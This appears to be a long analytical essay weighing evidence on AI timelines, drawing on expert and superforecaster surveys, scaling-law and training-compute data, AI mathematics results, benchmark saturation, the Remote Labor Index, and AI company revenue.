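*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports results from the fourth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, which ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. It solved five of 15 problems, so one more or one fewer would have changed its score by almost seven percentage points.

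The panel's forecasts about companies are more relevant to the later milestones. Experts gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more. Superforecasters gave the same chance by the end of 2033, and both groups gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Several such companies would suggest that AI was doing most of the work, whereas a single one could reach that value through one lucky product. Superforecasters may therefore expect something like an AC in the early 2030s, well before their median AGI date of 2047.

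Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most of the questions. A future wave of the survey would be more useful if it asked how much AI will have sped up AI progress by a given date, since generalists and insiders seem to disagree about that.

### Results to watch for in 2027 and 2028

The probabilities below are judgments. They assume that someone runs each test and that there is no deliberate slowdown. The fast view is that AGI will arrive by about 2030, and the slow view is that it will arrive in the 2040s or later.

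| Result | Fast | Slow | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2027, evaluators with inside access credit AI with a speedup of at least 2.5x at a leading company | 45% | 10% | Fast, 4.5 to 1 | Slow, 1.6 to 1 |
| By end of 2027, an agent achieves 80% of the gain from a human training method it has not seen | 60% | 25% | Fast, 2.4 to 1 | Slow, 1.9 to 1 |
| By end of 2028, original authors accept most agent-written papers in at least ten tests like that of Kirgis and colleagues | 75% | 35% | Fast, 2.1 to 1 | Slow, 2.6 to 1 |
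| By end of 2028, the median researcher at a leading company would give up 90% of headcount to keep frontier AI | 60% | 20% | Fast, 3 to 1 | Slow, 2 to 1 |
| At end of 2028, evaluators with inside access find that AI's speedup is still below 2x at every leading company | 15% | 60% | Slow, 4 to 1 | Fast, 2.1 to 1 |

On the fast view, the probability of a reported 2.5x speedup is only 45%, because the view's supporters could be right about the direction but wrong about 2027. On the slow view, it is still 10%, mainly because METR's current range already runs from 1.3x to 3x, so measurement error alone could produce such a report.

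The two research tests have lower ratios when agents succeed, because a generalist can accept that AI will become good at narrow, well-defined research without expecting it to master other occupations. Insiders would find it harder to explain failure in 2028. For example, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, gives at least a 60% chance in *Automating AI Research* that by the end of 2028 AI could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. An AI that could do that should be able to write papers that experts accept.

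The headcount question relaxes the definition of AC and extends it to researchers. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, an answer of 90% would mean a labor uplift of about 3x. Companies should ask researchers to compare frontier AI with no AI at all, because a comparison with last year's model would miss most of the gain.

A speedup still below 2x at the end of 2028 would be the strongest evidence against the insiders' view, because AI would have had two more years to improve and the feedback loop they predict would have had time to appear. A reader who gives the fast view a 10% chance would lower that to about 3%. If evaluators instead reported 2.5x at the end of 2027, she would raise it to 33%. The ratios in the table can't be multiplied together, because the results overlap.

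## Gains from larger training runs

Dario Amodei's forecast of powerful AI by mid-2028 assumes that scaling laws keep holding. Skeptics have argued since late 2024 that larger training runs no longer bring worthwhile gains. Companies will probably finish several much larger runs before 2030, but the results will support one side over the other only if observers can tell how much of a model's improvement came from the size of its run.

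### What scaling laws predict

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. GPT-4's run took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Most of that was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how companies score these predictions. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

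Loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, as Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. For compute alone, a common form is

$$L(C)=L_\infty+a\,C^{-b}$$

C is compute, and researchers fit *a* and *b* to smaller runs. L<sub>∞</sub> is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If *b* were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would remove 11% of the remaining avoidable error, so each increase would help less than the last even if the law held exactly. The note *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* argues that "diminishing returns" should mean results worse than the known power law predicts.

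The law predicts a model's loss, but not what the model can do at that loss. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

### Four sources of progress

A model's score can rise because of more pretraining, more reinforcement learning (RL), more compute spent while answering, or better algorithms and data. Researchers can use OpenAI's losses to hold one of these factors roughly fixed. Anthropic's chief science officer answered OpenAI's post with his own data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports how Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

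| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Pretraining explains almost none of the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI used much more RL to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, so the gain came from RL and thinking time together. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of it to RL. GPT-4.5, which had more pretraining than GPT-4o but did not reason this way, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Comparing only GPT-4.5 and o3 could hide this benefit of pretraining, because o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite weaker pretraining.

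Algorithms are harder to hold fixed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, millions of times less than a frontier run, and some methods help more at larger scales, so their gains come from scale and algorithms jointly. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but might be worth a factor of four at 10<sup>25</sup>.

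A clean test would compare two models with the same design and data, one pretrained with ten times the compute of the other, and give both the same RL and thinking time. No frontier company has published such a test.

### Progress before and after 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on nearly 40 benchmarks and is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, but warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

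Larger runs don't explain the acceleration. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, Epoch AI has measured gains of 14 points a year at the frontier, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But RL, inference compute and the length of models' reasoning grew together, so Epoch's data can't show how much each contributed. One of Epoch's four measures of capability also doesn't show the acceleration.

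### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, that is 1.2 to 5.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or roughly 6 to 28 times GPT-4's compute. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* puts the increase at nearly tenfold.

GPT-4.5 probably disappointed OpenAI. Epoch thinks it began as an attempt at GPT-5, and earlier generations had each used about 100 times the compute of the one before. Skeptics felt vindicated, having read headlines about the death of scaling since the previous fall. The technical note *GPT 4.5* calls the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the disappointment as widespread.

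That verdict was too harsh. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, 8 points above the latest GPT-4o, and that gain is more than a year's progress for models without reasoning. It looked weak because o1, a reasoning model, had already scored 142.7. Nobody outside OpenAI could say whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the power law, since the company had published neither the model's compute nor its predicted loss.

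The better argument against scale is that cheaper models soon caught up. Less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5 came out, GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 and cost far less to run. OpenAI then concentrated on RL. Epoch estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, which is how GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 in August 2025 with less compute.

### The large models of 2026

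Claude Mythos Preview revived the argument for larger models. Anthropic kept it from general release because its abilities had increased so much, and charged selected partners five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, whose author had not expected such a jump, uses Anthropic's own index to estimate a rise from about 153 to 161 in two months, which would have taken about six months at the previous pace. Nine days later Anthropic released Opus 4.7, from its smaller line, which returned to the earlier trend, as one would expect if size caused the jump. However, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and kept the details secret, so better algorithms may explain part of the jump.

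The public index shows no similar break. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best ECI score rose at 15 points a year, the same pace as before. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* guesses that Anthropic's index contains more agentic and coding tasks, while the top scores on Epoch's depend mainly on mathematics. A smaller model also caught up again in July, when Opus 5 scored 161.6, within the margin of error of Fable 5's 162.5. The large run may still have been necessary, because companies can train smaller models on the output of larger ones.

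The evidence from OpenAI is clearer on pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026) published the company's pretraining record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. This is evidence against the view that pretraining is exhausted. But the test data is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI may also have trained its newer models on more code, which would lower this loss without helping much in law or accounting.

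The faster fall also doesn't show that size was responsible. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president told an interviewer GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. Three months on that many of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would be roughly 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about three times the middle of the range for GPT-4.5. But OpenAI credits pretraining, RL and alignment research together in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

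Anthropic then disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is below even the low estimate for GPT-4.5. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, guesses that Opus 4.8 is one of these models. If he is right, Anthropic improved on GPT-4.5 by 20 ECI points in 15 months without using more compute.

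This partly supports the insiders' forecasts, because progress that comes mainly from research can continue when chips run short. It also makes those forecasts depend more on that research continuing to succeed, whether people or AI do it.

### Whether reinforcement learning gave a one-time boost

Expanding RL cost companies little at first because it used so little compute. Epoch reported in 2025 that companies had typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it, and cited an estimate that RL compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL would match pretraining after eight months and could then grow only about as fast as the total compute budget. Epoch expected the rapid growth to last little more than a year, until about the end of 2026.

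If the boost was a one-off, it added about 14 points to the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026, which is more than two years of progress at the older rate. Growth in the index should then slow to perhaps 6 or 8 points a year.

One reply is that pretraining and RL reinforce each other. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* cites evidence that RL works much better on models with more pretraining compute, so each improvement in pretraining also makes RL more effective. Events in 2026 fit this fairly well. OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly just as RL progress was expected to slow, and METR's time horizon was still growing at its faster pace in November. But companies had neglected pretraining for two years, so the 2026 gains could be a second one-time boost.

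A related worry is that models do better only because they use more compute per answer, at a cost that can't keep rising. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes this. A reader's comment under it suggests checking whether the cost of answering doubles faster than the length of task a model can finish.

### What superforecasters expected in 2022

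Scaling was already a crux in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that teams arguing for early AGI said scaling laws might hold, while teams arguing for late AGI said they might fail, in which case AI would need new breakthroughs.

Hadshar and the institute also put some of the superforecasters' answers into a model by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when a developer could afford enough compute to train transformative AI (AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution). With those answers, the model gave about a 3% chance by 2030 and 20% by 2050, compared with 8% and 46% from Cotra's own 2020 inputs. If that much compute is affordable by 2030, the outcome will favor Cotra's inputs by 2.7 to 1, but if it isn't, the outcome will favor the superforecasters' by only 1.05 to 1.

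The 3% figure can't be scored yet, and it isn't a direct forecast because it depends on Cotra's estimate of how much compute is enough. Developments since then fit neither set of inputs well. For over two years, leading models used little more raw compute than GPT-4, which is consistent with a cautious forecast of spending, but they improved faster than ever. A superforecaster who was right about the size of training runs could still have been badly wrong about what the models would be able to do.

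### How large runs could be by 2029

Astra's run was probably close to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the largest run grows at the same rate, it will reach about 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP by the end of 2029. If it grows fivefold a year, the earlier rate for the largest runs according to Epoch's 2025 analysis, it will reach about 1.3 × 10<sup>29</sup>. The next three years will therefore bring about one to two tenfold increases, which will provide few data points on how gains change with training compute. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big run, delayed until January 2027, will be only about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

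Power shouldn't prevent the next increase in training size. Epoch's September 2026 ranking put the largest data center, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, enough for roughly half a million Blackwell chips. OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 chips online. A run 16 times the size of Astra's would need nearly 3 gigawatts on the same chips and schedule. Better chips would reduce the power needed, and companies can spread a run over several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

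Money is a tighter limit on the faster path. At $3 per chip-hour, three months on 100,000 chips costs about $650 million. At the same price per FLOP, the 2029 run would cost about $10 billion on the slower path and over $80 billion on the faster one, and AI revenue would have to grow enormously to pay for that. Good text for pretraining and realistic tasks for RL could also run short. Patel and Han found that better data has been the larger source of efficiency, which makes a data shortage more worrying for insiders.

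### What would favor each side

Neither side has said how much a tenfold increase in compute should achieve. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 suggests a gain of roughly 8 ECI points. A reasonable reading is that the fast view implies a gain of 10 or more, with improvement in work that companies didn't train for, and that the slow view implies about 5, mostly where a program can check the answer. Suppose a company published a matched pair of models, and the chance of a gain of at least 10 points was 55% under the fast view and 30% under the slow view. That gain would favor the fast view by 1.8 to 1, and a smaller one would favor the slow view by 1.6 to 1.

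The overall pace is easier to observe. If the fast view gives a 70% chance that the best ECI score rises by at least 24 points over 2027 and 2028, and the slow view gives 40%, a rise that large would favor the fast view by 1.8 to 1, and a smaller one would favor the slow view by 2 to 1. The strongest evidence against the insiders' fast view would be a rise of 16 points or less while the largest training runs grew at least fivefold. If the fast view gives that result a 10% chance and the slow view gives it 35%, it would favor the slow view by 3.5 to 1. The same slowdown during a chip shortage would be weaker evidence, because the shortage could explain it.

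According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI also links a loss of about 0.76 to its mathematical breakthroughs and expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. Starting from 0.76 at the end of 2026, loss would reach 0.70 in about five months at the recent pace, or in autumn 2029 at the pre-2026 pace. OpenAI should name the abilities it expects before it reaches that range, because almost any impressive result could count as transformative afterwards.

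Secrecy weakens all of these tests. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP, but the company gave only dates. Epoch AI looks for undisclosed large models partly by searching for benchmark scores as high as those of known large models. This is a sensible way to find them, but models found this way aren't independent evidence that compute raises scores.

Ryan Greenblatt guessed in the spring that Mythos Preview had used about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, while Nesov's guess for models of its class is 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If Opus 4.6 used 10<sup>26</sup> and compute caused the whole 8-point jump, the first guess implies 8 points per tenfold increase in compute and the second implies 17. Outsiders who don't know which guess is closer can't tell whether returns to scale are falling or rising. Companies could fix this by giving auditors the FLOP for each run, split between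 pretraining and RL, and letting them publish the ratio of compute between successive models.

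## Mathematics results and saturated benchmarks

Long-range forecasts about AI have had their clearest outcomes in mathematics, partly because anyone can check a published proof, while companies can keep the size of a training run secret. Most of the forecasts about mathematics were too slow, in one case by decades. How much this should change an AGI forecast depends on why AI improved so quickly at mathematics.

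### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the world's best school students attempt six problems. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the participants in its tournament when an AI would win gold. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in July 2025. It solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The likelihood ratio is

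$$\frac{P(\text{gold by 2025}\mid\text{experts})}{P(\text{gold by 2025}\mid\text{superforecasters})}=\frac{0.086}{0.023}\approx 3.7$$

A reader who trusted the two groups equally beforehand should now put 79% of her trust in the experts. If no AI had won gold by then, the likelihood ratio would have favored the superforecasters by only 1.07 to 1.

This changes her AGI forecast very little. One question in the same tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If she trusted the groups equally, her forecast would be 5%, and her new weights raise it to 7.3%. Even this small increase assumes that the group with the better Olympiad forecast is also better at forecasting AGI, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's subjects. Both groups thought gold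 by 2025 was unlikely, so the result is also a reason to consider timelines shorter than either group's.

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* puts AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's forecast for the same event below 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's above 16%, so the result favors Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1. But they were arguing about how suddenly AI would improve, which is a different dispute from the one between generalists and insiders.

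### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems written by mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a program checks the answer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more.

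The best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. His own LEAP forecast was 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most.

Part of the rise came from repairs to the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the main set and removed five more, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. If correct answers to all 128 of those problems had been marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 57% on the original version, and a score of 40% would have meant solving about 70% of the sound problems. That is the extreme case, but the models probably improved less than the jump from 40% to 94% suggests. The experts' forecast of 75% may even have been out of reach on the original version.

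Leaked answers don't explain the high scores on FrontierMath. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has most of the solutions, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found no significant difference between GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on those Epoch held back. Anthropic has no access to the solutions, and its Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected main set in June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

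Forecasters did much better when predicting one year ahead. Epoch AI found that the median forecast in a survey about 2025 was basically right on FrontierMath. The forecasts for 2030, however, assumed far too slow a pace of progress.

### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of this rank in about 2054.

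OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an internal system showed that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's staff suggested versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a related problem was solved, and passed useful ideas between groups.

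The 2054 date was questionable even before the result. The 2023 survey's median date for AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, seven years before the 2054 median for AI solving a famous problem in mathematics. The surveys asked different people, so the dates don't strictly contradict each other, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on either.

LEAP's forecasts were closer, though still cautious. *Wave 2* (2025), which collected answers in August and September, reports that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so the outcome barely separates the groups. Individual experts differed more. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less, a ratio of at least 5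 to 1.

Some forecasts were low because Clay's rules require at least two years between publication and a prize. Many of the low forecasters thought this made the early dates almost impossible, whatever AI could do. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has a similar problem, because it requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Its median forecast in June 2026 was December 2035. Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, a small prediction market with looser wording, gave 55% to 2025–2029 in July 2025.

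### The proofs of autumn 2026

On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly 9%. Mathematicians had left these problems open, so 9% is a better result than the same score would be on a benchmark.

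On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the conjecture and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that on the day of the release, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

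On December 2, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. An internal model found the five-page argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

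### Insight or automatic checking

Skeptics had said problems like these need insight that current AI lacks. In the LEAP survey, people with low forecasts wrote that a Millennium problem would take "deep conceptual breakthroughs", and many thought language models could not make them without a new architecture. One expert granted that AI could combine known techniques to get new results, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy.

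That claim is now wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found one of his favorite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions deeply creative. Much of what people call mathematical insight is applying a known technique where nobody had thought to use it.

The reply is that mathematics suits the way companies train AI. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score attempts, and a proof checker can judge millions of them with little computation and almost no error. Nothing comparable exists for a legal strategy or a plan to reorganize a hospital. This is a serious argument, and LEAP's high forecasters made it in advance, giving the ease of checking as a reason to expect success. Anyone who now uses it to play down the results should have expected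 them too.

The five-page counterexample is better evidence of insight than the Riemann proof, because a short argument leaves little room for brute persistence, though a long search may have preceded it. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). Work on that scale would be hopeless without a checker. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) relays Alpöge's account that he guided the search from a simpler setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

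These results favor the fast view of AGI timelines only modestly, because few of its supporters predicted them. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, yet he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, slightly below the median LEAP expert. Suppose a solution by the end of 2026 had a 15% chance under the fast view and an 8% chance under the slow view. The ratio is then 1.9 to 1, which would raise a reader's probability for the fast view from 10% to 17%. Like these results, METR's time horizon rests mostly on work that a program can score, so the two findings overlap.

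Solving more problems won't settle whether AI's mathematical skill extends beyond work that is easy to check, and new results may become harder to interpret. The mathematician Terence Tao argues that good open problems are running out. He points out that anyone can invent endless new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but the vast majority would teach nobody anything (Tao 2026). If important results slow in 2028, the cause could therefore be a shortage of good problems rather than a stall in AI progress.

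A better test is whether AI can choose what is worth proving. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls frontier AI superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, but automated checking can't distinguish a fruitful definition from a pointless one. The test would succeed if, by the end of 2028, at least three concepts or conjectures that AI proposed without human direction had each become the subject of papers by several unconnected groups of mathematicians. The chance of this might be 60% if AI's insight extends beyond checkable work and perhaps 20% if it doesn't. Success would therefore favor broad insight by 3 to 1, while failure would favor insight limited to checkable work by 2 to 1. METR's judgment tests measure a similar ability outside mathematics, and models have done badly on them so far.

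Mathematics also provides some evidence about diffusion. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Some of the rise could come from changes in disclosure, but this is very fast adoption in a field with no regulators, few customers and results that are easy to check. Practical benefits will take longer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas.

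### Why saturation is weak evidence

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Most people on both sides now expect any benchmark with short, automatically graded questions to saturate within a few years. If saturation by 2030 has a 98% chance on the fast view and a 95% chance on the slow view, then saturation favors the fast view by only 1.03 to 1. Failure to saturate would be more informative, favoring the slow view by 2.5 to 1. The date of saturation can still be informative if the two sides predicted different dates, as LEAP's experts and public did for FrontierMath.

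Saturation also looks more dramatic than it is. A benchmark contains problems of varied difficulty, and a model that improves steadily gains few points while most of them are too hard, many points when most are near its limit, and few again at the end. Log-odds correct for this:

$$\text{log-odds}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the share of problems solved. The table follows an imaginary line of models that starts at 2% and gains 2 units of log-odds every year.

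| Year | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | |
| 1 | 13% | 11 |
| 2 | 53% | 40 |
| 3 | 89% | 36 |
| 4 | 98% | 9 |

The scores alone misleadingly suggest that AI leapt forward in the second year and stalled in the fourth. Todd says his own error came partly from not fully appreciating that going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, the programming benchmark, show how large an error the mistake can cause. The median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030, a rise of 1.1 units in four years, which is about half of one year's gain in the table. Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, and reports that the best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

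Log-odds become unreliable near 100%, where a few bad questions can hide a real improvement. If 3% of the answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and the benchmark can't measure progress beyond that. Epoch AI advises designers of new benchmarks to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only problems, short tasks, easy grading and the assumption that human experts do better.

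### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name whose tasks are not easy to grade. AI agents were given real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators judged whether each result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

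That is a gain of 3.3 units of log-odds in just over a year. FrontierMath's rise from 40% to 94% was 3.2 units in nine months, though the corrections account for some of it. So AI has improved very quickly even on work that no program can grade, which is evidence against the idea that its progress is confined to checkable tasks. But success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success on the freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index in September, but it scored only about 21% on the projects, half the score of the newer Fable 5.2.

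The index still measures much less than LEAP's definition of AGI requires. A freelance project comes with a brief and ends with a deliverable, while most jobs involve colleagues, changing priorities and responsibility for what happens afterwards.

The next table extends the current pace, about 3.2 units a year, and two slower ones.

| Pace from November 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
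| Same as the past year | 96% | over 99% |
| Half | 81% | 96% |
| A quarter | 64% | 80% |

The index could therefore saturate within two years even if progress slows a lot, and an early checkpoint is the most useful. The last row of the table below needs a harder set of projects, which somebody should start collecting now. The probabilities are judgments and assume no deliberate slowdown.

| Result | Fast view | Slow view | If it happens | If it does not |
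|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score is at least 80% at the end of 2027 | 60% | 30% | Fast, 2 to 1 | Slow, 1.8 to 1 |
| Best score is still below 70% at the end of 2028 | 10% | 30% | Slow, 3 to 1 | Fast, 1.3 to 1 |
| By the end of 2028, agents match professionals on half of a new set of month-long projects with changing briefs | 60% | 20% | Fast, 3 to 1 | Slow, 2 to 1 |

A reader who gives the fast view a 10% chance would raise that to 18% if the best score reached 80% by the end of 2027, and lower it to 6% if it didn't. As with the time horizon, the 2028 score should then replace the 2027 one.

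These thresholds would be easier to interpret with a human baseline. A second freelancer wouldn't match the first on every project, so 70% might already be what a typical professional would score, and a plateau there wouldn't be evidence that progress had stalled. Paying freelancers to redo a sample of the projects would show the benchmark's real ceiling.

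## Revenue of AI companies

Revenue reflects what customers now pay AI companies to do, whereas the projects in the Remote Labor Index are work that clients once paid freelancers to do. A company can inflate its revenue for a quarter or two, but customers who get little from a product eventually stop buying it. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the explosion in AI revenue as its first piece of evidence.

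AI revenue of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars is consistent with both views, because firms can buy AI tools out of their software budgets without changing how they work. Trillions would have to come largely from what firms now pay people, which would require them to change how they work. On the slow view, that change takes decades, so the two views' predictions should diverge as revenue grows from billions to trillions.

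### What counts as revenue

AI companies usually publicize run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, gives Anthropic's formula:

$$13\times(\text{usage fees over 28 days})+12\times(\text{monthly subscription fees})$$

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, up from about $71 billion a month earlier. Its recognized revenue, which is what it earned in a past period under accounting rules, was $17.0 billion for July to September, or $68 billion a year. The run-rate is higher mainly because it describes a later date, but one busy month can inflate it, and no outsider has verified it, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) points out. Some of the revenue may also not last, because Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of this year's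 total came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026).

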